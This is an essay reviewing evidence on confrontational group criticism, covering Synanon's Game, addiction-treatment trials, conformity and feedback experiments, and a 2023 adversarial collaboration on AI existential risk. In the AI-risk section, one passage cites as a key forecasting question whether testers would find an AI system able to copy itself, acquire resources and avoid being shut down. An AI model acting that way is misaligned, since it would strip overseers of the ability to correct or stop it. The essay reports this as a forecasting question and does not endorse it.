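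An early resident describes the Game in TOTA's *Self-Help TC Movement 1950's to present* as a two-hour session in which about a dozen people sat in a circle. They accused one player of something, he defended himself, and they eventually moved on to someone else. Players could swear, lie, exaggerate and try to humiliate anyone, but they could not use or threaten violence. The magazine Cabinet (2012) gives only one other rule, a ban on drugs. The Game had no leader and the same rules applied to everyone, so a newcomer could in principle call a director a liar, though he still had to take the director's orders outside the Game.

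That equality applied only during the Game. In a "haircut", another practice of Synanon and the communities that copied it, senior residents harshly criticized a newcomer and told him how to improve. Residents who misbehaved might have to shave their heads or wear a sign with a request for help growing up.

Because players could make things up, a member learned very little from an accusation. She could not tell whether the others had noticed a real fault or were trying to get a reaction. Their criticisms were also not independent, because players could repeat elsewhere whatever someone had disclosed, and the community circulated a psychological profile of each member so that everyone would give that person consistent feedback. Criticism from twelve people using the same profile may add little to the judgment of the person who wrote it.

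Some players thought the Game saved them. The early resident recalls that it kept a group of recovering addicts on track and gave them an outlet for anger and self-pity. A former player quoted in Cabinet remembered that the first time "it absolutely destroys you". Both accounts may well be accurate. White and Miller strongly oppose the method, but they grant that members supported one another as intensely as they attacked. Synanon also gave people a drug-free home, and more responsibility and status as their behavior improved, so someone who recovered there had no way to tell which of these had helped.

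According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Synanon Church*, the sociologist Richard Ofshe estimated that only 65 of the 6,000 to 10,000 people who lived at Synanon between 1958 and 1968 were rehabilitated, or about 1 per cent at most. The figure excludes people who stayed sober by remaining in Synanon, as most of those who completed the programme did. The US Senate took a more favourable view, calling Synanon a "man-made miracle on the beach of Santa Monica".

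### From rehabilitation to a closed community

By 1967 Synanon had more than 800 residents and was admitting people who had never been addicts. The next year it replaced its two-year programme with a lifetime one, according to *Playing the Game* by Breaking Code Silence, an organisation that campaigns for survivors of such programmes. The maximum length of a Game grew from about an hour to 72 hours. By 1975 Dederich had declared Synanon a religion and given himself a large salary. He used "the wire", a system that broadcast to every Synanon site at once, to humiliate members who displeased him. Players were still equal under the rules of the Game, but only Dederich could denounce someone to the whole community whenever he chose.

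In 1977 Dederich pressed men to have vasectomies and pregnant women to have abortions. He then told couples to separate and take new partners. Many members, including married ones, obeyed.

Members could object in the Game, where they could say anything. But the Game was supposed to be where they dumped their "emotional garbage" so that they could be happy and responsible everywhere else. Other players could therefore treat a complaint about an order as a fact about the person complaining, and they would attack him for it. Management could learn who disagreed without having to consider whether they were right. Some members left rather than obey, which made those who remained more united.

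Historians disagree about why Synanon changed. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Synanon* recounts that Ofshe studied the organisation while it was still operating and worked with the journalists Dave and Cathy Mitchell on an investigation that led to a Pulitzer Prize. He thought its managers had deliberately remade it in stages. Rod Janzen, who interviewed former members and listened to Synanon's recordings, denies that it was a cult and attributes its decline to the drinking and manic depression of its founder, Dederich. The two accounts are compatible, because Janzen's mainly explains why Dederich gave such orders and Ofshe's mainly explains why people obeyed them. On either account, almost 20 years of compulsory frankness did not correct Dederich.

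Synanon also gave up its ban on violence and armed some of its members. *The Story of This Drug Rehab-Turned-Violent Cult* (Aron, 2018) describes the beating of a former member and the attack on Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had sued the group. In October 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in Morantz's mailbox. It bit him, but he survived. Dederich pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder in 1980. In 1984 a federal judge threw out Synanon's lawsuit over its tax exemption after finding that members had systematically destroyed tapes and documents. The surviving recordings may therefore give too favourable a picture.

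The Game alone can't explain the violence. White and Miller count more than 500 American treatment programmes modelled on Synanon by the mid-1970s, and few are known to have attacked their critics this way. Synanon also had a leader nobody could remove and members who had given up their lives outside the group.

### Confrontation in ordinary clinics

Clinics that took up confrontation justified it with a theory about denial. The psychiatrist Harry Tiebout argued in the 1940s and 1950s that defences such as denial kept alcoholics from seeing themselves accurately. Later counsellors concluded that only a "dynamite charge" would get through. In 1983 the *Wall Street Journal* described a meeting at which colleagues surrounded an executive and threatened to fire him unless he sought help. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director told him to shut up and said that alcoholics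 are liars, which meant that nothing the executive said could count in his favour.

White and Miller found no scientific basis for this theory. People with addictions vary in personality about as much as other people do. In one group, patients who showed more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better afterwards. Counsellors believed that their clients were always in denial, but accusing people makes them defensive, so the counsellors may have caused much of the denial they saw.

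Hazelden, a treatment centre in Minnesota, introduced a "hot seat" in 1967 for patients who had relapsed. One patient sat in the middle while the others assessed him on a sheet of 23 items, of which 22 were character defects. Patients filling in such a sheet will find defects in almost anyone. In the late 1970s the staff stopped using the hot seat with women. On the men's units they added good qualities to the sheet, moved the patient's chair back into the circle and renamed it the "love seat". By 1985 Hazelden was telling other clinics that it had found a better method.

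In Synanon, everyone had both attacked others and been attacked. In many clinics, the staff confronted patients who could not confront them back, and some of the patients were teenagers, mentally ill, or there on a court's orders. White and Miller think these changes made the method more dangerous. A research director who criticises junior staff but is never criticised in turn has made the first of these changes.

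### The trials

The best-known trial is *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993). The researchers offered 42 problem drinkers (18 women and 24 men) a two-session check-up of their drinking. They randomly assigned them to confrontational counselling, client-centred counselling (in which the counsellor listens and draws out the client's own reasons to change) or a waiting list. Across the trial, drinking fell by 57 per cent within six weeks of the check-up and was still down a year later.

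Clients in the client-centred group cut their drinking by 69 per cent and those in the confrontational group by 41 per cent, but with so few people, the difference was not statistically significant. Confrontation produced significantly more resistance, and clients who resisted more did worse at one year.

The researchers also coded tapes of the sessions and found that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later. The correlation was 0.65, so confrontation statistically accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in drinking. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, though people often cite it as proof that confrontation makes drinkers worse. Counsellors may have confronted the clients who were already drinking most or showing least interest in stopping.

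In *Differential Treatment Model*, Annis and Chan (1983) randomly assigned 100 offenders with alcohol and drug problems to an intensive eight-week group programme and 50 to routine prison care. A year after release, the programme had no overall effect on any of three measures of reoffending. But offenders with a high self-image had fewer and less serious reconvictions after the programme than after routine care, while those with a low self-image did worse.

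If this is right, a treatment can help some people and harm others even when its average effect is zero. But the pattern appeared on only two of the three measures, and a second trial would need to confirm it. The Stanford study offers little support, since low self-esteem alone did not predict injury there.

White and Miller reviewed these and many other studies and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps people with addictions. Their other results include these:

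| Trial | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter group for 46 alcoholic inpatients, Norway, 1972 | Usual treatment alone | No significant difference in drinking at six months |
| Film of patients while drunk, shown to them sober, 1971 | Treatment without the film | 56% dropped out, against 10% |
| Confrontational group for drinkers, 1978 | Behavioural group therapy | Four times the dropout rate, with no better results among those who stayed |
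| Seven-week confrontational programme, Australia, 1989 | One session of advice | No difference |
| Confrontational ward for older veterans, Texas, 1992 | Ward with empathic staff | Less than half the abstinence rate at one year |

Many of these trials were too small to rule out a useful effect. If the Norwegian researchers split their 46 patients evenly, they could have reliably detected only a huge benefit, such as a rise in abstinence from 30 to 70 per cent. The two wards in Texas presumably differed in other ways besides their tone.

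The review has its own problems. It is a narrative review with no stated method for finding and grading studies, and William Miller helped develop motivational interviewing, the main rival to confrontation. It reports that Annis and Chan's trial found harm to offenders with low self-esteem but leaves out the benefit to the others. It also cites a 1979 report by Annis on 150 inmates, which looks like the same trial counted twice.

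Even so, the results are one-sided. No trial clearly favored a harsh style, though many of the researchers expected confrontation to win. If it had a large benefit, that should have shown up sometimes, even in small trials.

An earlier study of counsellors supports the same conclusion. Supervisors ranked nine counsellors, all delivering the same behaviour therapy, by how well they understood their clients, before anyone knew the clients' outcomes. The share of clients who had not improved after six months ranged from none for the most empathic counsellor to 75 per cent for the least. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* reports that empathy predicted two-thirds of the variance in drinking, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only nine counsellors.

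Later evidence is more modest. In 2014 the psychologist Molly Magill and colleagues combined studies of what counsellors and clients say to each other, and found that confronting and other directive behaviour was only weakly associated with what clients then said about changing. But clients who argued more against change tended to have worse outcomes. There seems to be no later systematic review of trials of confrontation itself.

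### Programmes for teenagers

Some of the harshest attack therapy programmes took in people who had the least choice about attending. Mel Wasserman, a businessman who knew Synanon's methods, founded CEDU in California in 1967 as a boarding school for troubled teenagers. Students sat through hours of group sessions called "raps", in which staff and other students shouted accusations at them. In Florida, a programme called the Seed used group pressure on young drug users, and in 1974 a Senate subcommittee compared its methods to the "brainwashing" of prisoners in the Korean War. In 1976, parents who admired the Seed founded Straight, which spread to several states. In 1983, a federal jury awarded $220,000 to Fred Collins, a college student whom Straight had held against his will.

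The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that it had found thousands of allegations of abuse at residential programmes for young people since 1990, some of them involving deaths. In 2005 alone, 33 states recorded 1,619 staff members involved in incidents of abuse. Campaign for Children's *Congress Passes Bill to Protect Children from Institutional Abuse* refers to a later, two-year investigation by the Senate Finance Committee. Such records establish that serious abuse happened, but they can't be used to calculate the risk to an average resident, because nobody knew how many teenagers were in these programmes. The records also don't separate group criticism from beatings, forced restraint and medical neglect.

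The *Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act* became law on 23 December 2024, after a campaign led by Paris Hilton, who says staff abused her as a teenager at Provo Canyon School in Utah. The law orders a study of youth residential programmes but does not regulate them. It gave the health department 45 days to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which must report within three years and then every two years for a decade.

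It is unclear whether the study has begun. NATSAP, the programmes' trade association, says in its *Statement on Implementation of the Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act Study* that the department is "unable to initiate the study" for now. Straight Arrow News' *Paris Hilton's Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act* later called it "underway" but gave no details. The agency responsible has lost many of its staff, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Staff and funding cuts gut SAMHSA*, and this may explain any delay. The first report is not due until December 2027.

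State officials have acted faster, using state rules. Schoenbaum (2026) reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Utah 'troubled teen' facility to support others* that in May 2026 Utah barred Provo Canyon from taking new clients after finding that staff had failed to get prompt medical care for a badly injured student. In July the state moved to close the school, and ABC News' *License revoked for boarding school where Paris Hilton says she was abused* (2026) reports that the state later revoked another of the school's licences.

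In a lawsuit against the Hyde School in Maine, a former student alleges that staff threatened her with forced labour unless she regularly submitted to attack therapy. The chair of the school's board says the suit "grossly mischaracterizes" its practices. If the allegation is true, the sessions could have revealed little about the students, because they had a strong reason to say whatever would end the sessions.

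### Warnings from people who care

The psychologist Douglas Polcin thinks researchers have condemned too many different practices under the name "confrontation". He defines confrontation as warning someone that bad things may happen unless they deal with their drinking or drug use. He surveyed people living in sober houses, where residents recovering from addiction support one another. Most of those who had received such warnings described them as supportive and helpful.

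This is good evidence that people can welcome an unpleasant warning. It doesn't support the Game, because Polcin's definition requires no insults, invented charges or crowd. The evidence also relies on the residents' own judgments of the warnings, which can miss harm, since some of the students injured at Stanford still recommended encounter groups to others. Nobody randomly assigned the residents to trusted or distrusted critics, so they may have trusted the critics whose warnings they already agreed with.

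Trust could still matter a great deal. A housemate sees when someone comes home drunk, and has less reason than a stranger to exaggerate. But having had the same problem does not seem to be enough, since White and Miller report that counsellors in recovery are neither more nor less effective than others.

The trials also suggest that blunt facts can work without an attack. Heavy drinkers who received a letter comparing their drinking with other people's cut down significantly without meeting a counsellor. In the 1993 trial, both groups had a check-up of their drinking, and both drank less. A man who reads in a letter that he drinks more than nine in ten men his age has a blunt fact he can check, but if a counsellor calls him a liar, he learns mainly what the counsellor thinks of him.

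A colleague can be just as blunt about research by saying that a result disappears when two data points are removed. The criticism may upset the researcher, but she can rerun the analysis to check it. If the colleague also calls her too vain to look for her own mistakes, she has no similar way to check the accusation and may defend herself instead.

A painful truth may not help even when it is delivered without abuse. Some American courts send drunk drivers to hear from people who have lost relatives in crashes. The speakers tell the truth and have no need to insult anyone, and offenders leave feeling ashamed and guilty. When judges assigned offenders at random, attending made no difference to reoffending among first offenders, but repeat offenders who attended reoffended more than those who did not.

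### From patients to researchers

These trials measured drinking, relapse and reoffending, and none measured whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. Mostly, nobody doubted the central criticism that the patient drank too much or used drugs. The trials therefore tested whether harshness gets people to act on true criticism, and found no sign that it does. A research group usually has a harder problem because the critics may be wrong about the project, and a method that failed to make people act on sound criticism has no obvious advantage there.

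Criticism could work better for researchers than for these patients. A drinker often knows that he drinks too much and has trouble stopping, while a researcher may be unaware of a flaw in her plan that she could fix in an afternoon. Researchers are also less likely to have an addiction or a criminal record, so we can infer almost nothing about their risk of harm from the patients' rates of relapse and dropout.

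The defensiveness seen in addiction treatment probably carries over to research groups. In a 1985 experiment that White and Miller cite, therapists alternated between instructing and supporting clients within a session, and the clients' resistance rose with instruction and fell with support. The clients were mothers learning to manage difficult children, so the reaction does not depend on addiction. When a researcher argues with everything her colleagues say, she may be reacting to how they said it.

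## Controlled experiments on conformity, feedback and dissent

The addiction trials did not measure whether criticism makes people's beliefs more accurate. In a laboratory, a psychologist can choose a question with a known answer, have all but one member of a group give the same wrong answer on purpose, and count how often the remaining person agrees with them.

### Yielding to a unanimous group

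In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch seated each student among six to eight others who were secretly helping him, and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In most rounds the helpers gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn came. The 123 students followed them in 36.8 per cent of these rounds, though people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which Rod Bond and Peter Smith found an average rate of 25 per cent across 44 close replications.

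The students still gave the right answer in almost two-thirds of the rounds, and about a quarter of them never gave in. Following the others can be sensible, because if seven people with normal eyesight disagree with you about a line, you are usually wrong. When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, many who had yielded said they had begun to doubt their own eyes. Others said they knew the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out.

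Asch then varied the set-up. When one helper gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when one helper gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's, so seeing someone disagree seems to have been enough to help. The benefit disappeared if the dissenting helper joined the majority halfway through. When the helpers spoke aloud but the student wrote his answers down, errors dropped by about two-thirds. Much of the yielding was therefore compliance, though some students still wrote down the group's wrong answer when nobody would hear it.

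A researcher facing eight critics might defend a sound project more readily if one colleague spoke up for it, or if the critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Another precaution is to write down one's own judgment before hearing the group's. Among about 100 students tested by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955), those who did this made far fewer errors. But in all these experiments the group was wrong whenever it disagreed with the student, so resisting the group always counted as accuracy. When the critics are right, the same precaution could help someone hold on to a mistake.

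Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in 2021 with 210 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each judged ten sets of lines alongside five helpers, who gave wrong answers for six of them. Participants paid a flat fee gave the same wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, and the rate ranged from 10 to 47 per cent depending on the lines. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity* lists one other replication of Asch's 1956 paper, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, with a rate of 35.4 per cent. The effect has therefore lasted 70 years and isn't limited to American students.

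Nothing depended on judging Asch's lines correctly, and people may resist the group more when accuracy matters. In Bern, a second group of students earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25 per cent. Other experiments found that rewards can also increase conformity. In a 1996 experiment with 90 participants that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues asked people to identify men they had seen in pictures, and offered some of them $20 for being among the most accurate. The prize halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In a later online experiment with 391 people, payment also made participants more likely to choose the most popular answer to trivia questions.

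Baron's sample was small, but the pattern fits informational influence, which should be strongest when people are unsure. Members of a high-stakes research community are often unsure, so caring more about the truth may make them rely more on one another's opinions.

The Bern students also answered five political questions aloud after hearing the helpers. When the helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of students said so too, compared with 29 per cent when the helpers said the opposite. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Nobody answered the questions alone, so this figure combines the helpers' influence in both directions. The questionnaire that followed measured personality and intelligence, so it can't show whether anyone's political views had changed.

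Two other experiments suggest that some opinion change goes beyond public compliance. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* reports an experiment with 58 participants. Of those who discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes with people who all disagreed with them, 38 per cent changed their stated opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read opposing information. The discussion supplied arguments as well as pressure, so some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The same article cites work by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that political attitudes stayed changed after people met a unanimously opposed group, even when no one discussed the issue or gave reasons. That looks more like private acceptance than compliance.

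### Painful entry and loyalty to the group

People who go through something unpleasant to join a group may also judge the group too kindly. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this in 1959 with 63 college women who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. A third first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Another third read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to what they thought was their new group talking. It was a recording about the mating behaviour of animals that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could.

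The women who had gone through the embarrassing test rated the discussion 97.6 out of 135 on average, compared with 81.8 and 80.2 in the other two groups. Aronson and Mills attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. A woman who has humiliated herself to join a boring group can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the group isn't boring. Psychologists call this effort justification.

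Reading explicit passages might have made the women more interested in the topic, or relief might have put them in a good mood. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson (1966) therefore used electric shocks. Women who thought the shocks were a test for joining liked a dull group more after strong shocks than after weak ones. Stronger shocks did not have this effect on women who received them for an unrelated reason.

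Studies of real initiations have given the idea much less support. Hein Lodewijkx and Joseph Syroit (1997) studied new members of a Dutch student society and found that harsher treatment made them lonelier and more frustrated, which lowered their liking for the group. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas (2022) followed 126 recruits to an American fraternity and found little sign that harsher hazing made them feel closer to it. These researchers could not randomly assign anyone to harsh treatment, but their participants were joining groups they would go on belonging to, whereas Aronson and Mills's participants rated their group within minutes and never met it.

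A 2024 study by David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues also casts doubt on the explanation. It tested dissonance theory in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, others wrote one without being offered much choice, and a third group wrote a neutral essay. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change their opinions most, since they can't tell themselves they were forced, but they changed no more than the second group. The laboratories did not test painful initiations, so Aronson and Mills's result might still be correct, but psychologists should be less confident about why it happened.

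This result also weakens the argument that volunteers may be easier to persuade than captives in thought reform because they can't attribute their agreement to coercion. The low-choice essay writers were nothing like prisoners, but the experiment does not support the idea that feeling free makes people easier to persuade. Both groups who argued against their own opinion moved towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote the neutral essay. Asking a researcher to write the case against her own project may therefore change her mind a little, whether or not the case is good.

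Effort justification could explain why the Stanford students in the groups with the most aggressive leaders were the most enthusiastic at the end, even though those groups had the most casualties. But many of those leaders were also charismatic and warm, which is enough to explain the students' enthusiasm.

### Feedback about the task and feedback about the self

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, covered 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which means that the average person who received feedback would do better than about 66 per cent of people who received none.

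However, more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that people did worse after feedback. With an average of 39 observations per effect, chance alone would make only roughly one in ten negative if feedback always helped by 0.41. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error couldn't account for their results. Whether the feedback was positive or negative couldn't account for them either, so telling people they had done badly was not in general worse than telling them they had done well.

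Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions*, argue that feedback can help or harm performance. In their theory, people compare their performance with a standard and try to close the gap. Feedback shifts their attention among the details of how to do the task, the task as a whole, and themselves. A student who learns that she has misplaced a decimal point looks at the sum again. If she is told instead that she is careless, she may start thinking about whether that is true, what her teacher thinks of her and how to look less foolish, which leaves less attention for the arithmetic. She can also close the gap by lowering her standard or deciding that the teacher is wrong.

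John Hattie and Helen Timperley (2007) tabulated some of the comparisons that Kluger and DeNisi used to test the theory. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Type of feedback or task | Average effect | Average effect otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback meant to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Strong threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback that gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
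| Feedback that shows change since the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Praise helped almost as little as threats to self-esteem did. If feedback failed only because it hurt people's feelings, praise should have worked well, so this result favours the theory about attention. The last row is discouraging for research groups, because research is among the most complex tasks.

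The theory has weaknesses. The experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, and few researchers measured where people's attention went. Without that measurement, anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that the feedback must have drawn attention to the self. Many of the tasks were simple tests of memory or reaction time. The feedback was also usually correct, whereas a colleague's opinion of an unfinished project may not be.

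In later meta-analyses, feedback helps on average, but its effects vary widely. CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings*, a review of evidence for managers, cites Hattie's synthesis of 23 earlier meta-analyses, which gave an average effect size of 0.73. Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and Hattie (2020) analysed 435 individual studies and found a lower average of 0.48. The effect was 0.24 for simple reward or punishment and 0.99 for feedback that also explained how to do the task and how to monitor one's own work. All of these studies were about education.

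"360-degree" feedback, in which an employee receives ratings of their conduct from bosses, colleagues and subordinates, is closer to a feedback session. James Smither, Manuel London and Richard Reilly (2005) pooled 24 studies that rated people again later. Ratings from bosses and subordinates improved by about 0.15 standard deviations, and ratings from colleagues by only 0.05. The ratings were mostly written and anonymous, so a face-to-face session might do better or worse. Still, such feedback usually changes people only a little, so organisers have little reason to expect one evening of colleagues' frank opinions to transform somebody.

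If Kluger and DeNisi are right, a session about a member's character is less likely to help, because it deliberately directs her attention to herself. It could still be worth holding if her character is the problem. More comments on his equations won't help a physicist who ignores every warning from junior colleagues. But his colleagues could give him something to work on, such as a list of the last five warnings he ignored and what went wrong each time.

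### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Asch's experiments with an ally suggest that one dissenter can make a whole group more honest. Some groups try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the plan, whatever they think of it. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) gave a business case to 120 MBA students working in small groups. Groups with a devil's advocate, or with two halves arguing for opposed plans, made better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus. Yet members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and more eager to keep working together, so members' feelings about a method were a poor guide to the quality of the recommendations it produced.

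A devil's advocate may be better than no critic, but in a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a real dissenter thought of more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. This held whether or not the others knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In a related experiment the same year, people who had heard a devil's advocate tended to think up new arguments for the view they already held.

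One reason may be that the group learns little from the mere fact that a devil's advocate, or anyone else required to criticize, has objected, so only the arguments count. When a colleague risks her popularity to object, the others have some reason to think something is wrong even before she explains what.

Nemeth's team counted and graded ideas, whereas Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) used a problem with a correct answer. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of several job candidates. Each member got only part of the information, so nobody could identify the best candidate without hearing from the others. Groups that disagreed at first were more likely to choose correctly than groups that agreed, even when all three members had started with a wrong choice, because disagreement made them talk longer and share more of what they knew. This is the best experimental evidence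 that dissent can make a group's judgment more accurate, and it did not require anyone to be harsh.

Traditional brainstorming forbids people to criticise one another's ideas, on the theory that fear of criticism keeps them quiet. Nemeth and colleagues (2004) asked groups of students in the United States and France how to reduce traffic congestion. They told some groups not to criticise, told others to debate and even criticise, and gave the rest no special instruction. In general, the groups told to debate produced the most ideas. However, the students had no personal stake in the ideas they were allowed to criticise, and nobody checked whether those ideas would reduce congestion.

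Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn (2012) combined 116 studies of conflict in 8,880 teams, mostly surveys in which members reported how much they disagreed. Relationship conflict, meaning friction over personalities and values, was associated with worse performance (a correlation of about −0.16). Task conflict, meaning disagreement about the content of the work, had almost no correlation with performance on average. The correlation was more positive in top management teams, in studies that measured performance by financial results or the quality of decisions, and in studies where task conflict did not go together with relationship conflict.

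Surveys can't show whether conflict causes poor performance, because a failing team may start quarrelling as a result of failing. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of conflict is a problem for group criticism, which can start both. A colleague who says that an experiment is pointless starts a task conflict. If he adds that the researcher chose it out of cowardice, he probably starts a relationship conflict too, and on these figures, arguing about the work does less good when the two occur together.

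### Strangers in a laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and brought together people who would never meet again. Franzen and Mader point out that their students were strangers, and that nobody knows whether friends would exert more pressure or make it easier to disagree. A researcher may find it easier to contradict a close colleague because she expects the friendship to survive, but she also has more to lose if it doesn't. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that students in the Bosnian replication conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders, which hints that friends may exert more pressure.

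A laboratory participant also has to answer within seconds, while a researcher can go home, rerun an analysis and change her mind back. But she will hear the same criticism repeatedly from the same people, with no debriefing to tell her that they were acting. The experiments show that pressure, effort and threats to self-esteem can affect people's judgments, but not how large those effects would be after a year in the same office. Ethics committees would be unlikely to approve a study that measured this by randomly assigning employees to have their colleagues attack their characters.

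### Two months of argument about AI risk

One project avoided several of these limits. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

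Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were worried about AI, and many came recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange turned combative.

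| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project began. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a milder kind of AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

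Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. At the end, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did, though some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. The two sides also agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried participants put it at 40 per cent.

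The sceptics and the worried participants differed over how fast the world changes and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that most things change slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before believing in it. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Eighty hours of debate about AI didn't settle this disagreement.

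The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, and came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it above 1 per cent, because that possibility alone would put today's figure above 0.1 per cent.

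Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence. They allow that deference could also be part of the reason, and they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

The project showed little sign of compliance or harm, since nobody had to give in and most participants were satisfied with the people they had argued against. But forecasts of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent are so far apart that at least one side must be badly wrong, and two months of civil, well-organised argument didn't reveal which. The sample was small, its members had been chosen because they disagreed, and no comparison group forecast for two months without talking to the other side. Scientists who test rival theories together seem to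 change their minds somewhat more. In a survey for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent described some change in belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Those scientists had usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible when the question is human extinction.

The sceptics came from a larger tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International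 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was, so the results don't show that the worried side was right. The median of everyone's forecasts, which can be calculated without anyone persuading anyone else, was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation.

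AI has kept advancing faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd has some stake in this conclusion because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also reports his own errors. He had expected AI to score 97 per cent on a difficult mathematics test in 2030, and it reached 94 per cent in September 2026.

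Forecasters have responded to these events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how members of a different panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, twice, nine months apart. Superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20, which more than halved the gap between them. Most individuals moved by less than a point. The question was how much AI will change society, so a forecaster could give a high rating and still expect the change to be for the better.

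## Field studies of psychological safety in work teams

Members of a hospital unit or a product team have to keep working together, unlike strangers in a laboratory, and they know from experience what happens to a colleague who admits a mistake. Researchers have surveyed thousands of such teams to find out whether people speak up more, and work better, when they don't expect to suffer for speaking up.

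### Medication errors in eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who now teaches at Harvard Business School, joined researchers counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected well-led units to have fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary on the practitioner website Psych Safety, describes her findings, which she published in 1996.

The researchers picked eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting only errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about how their unit worked.

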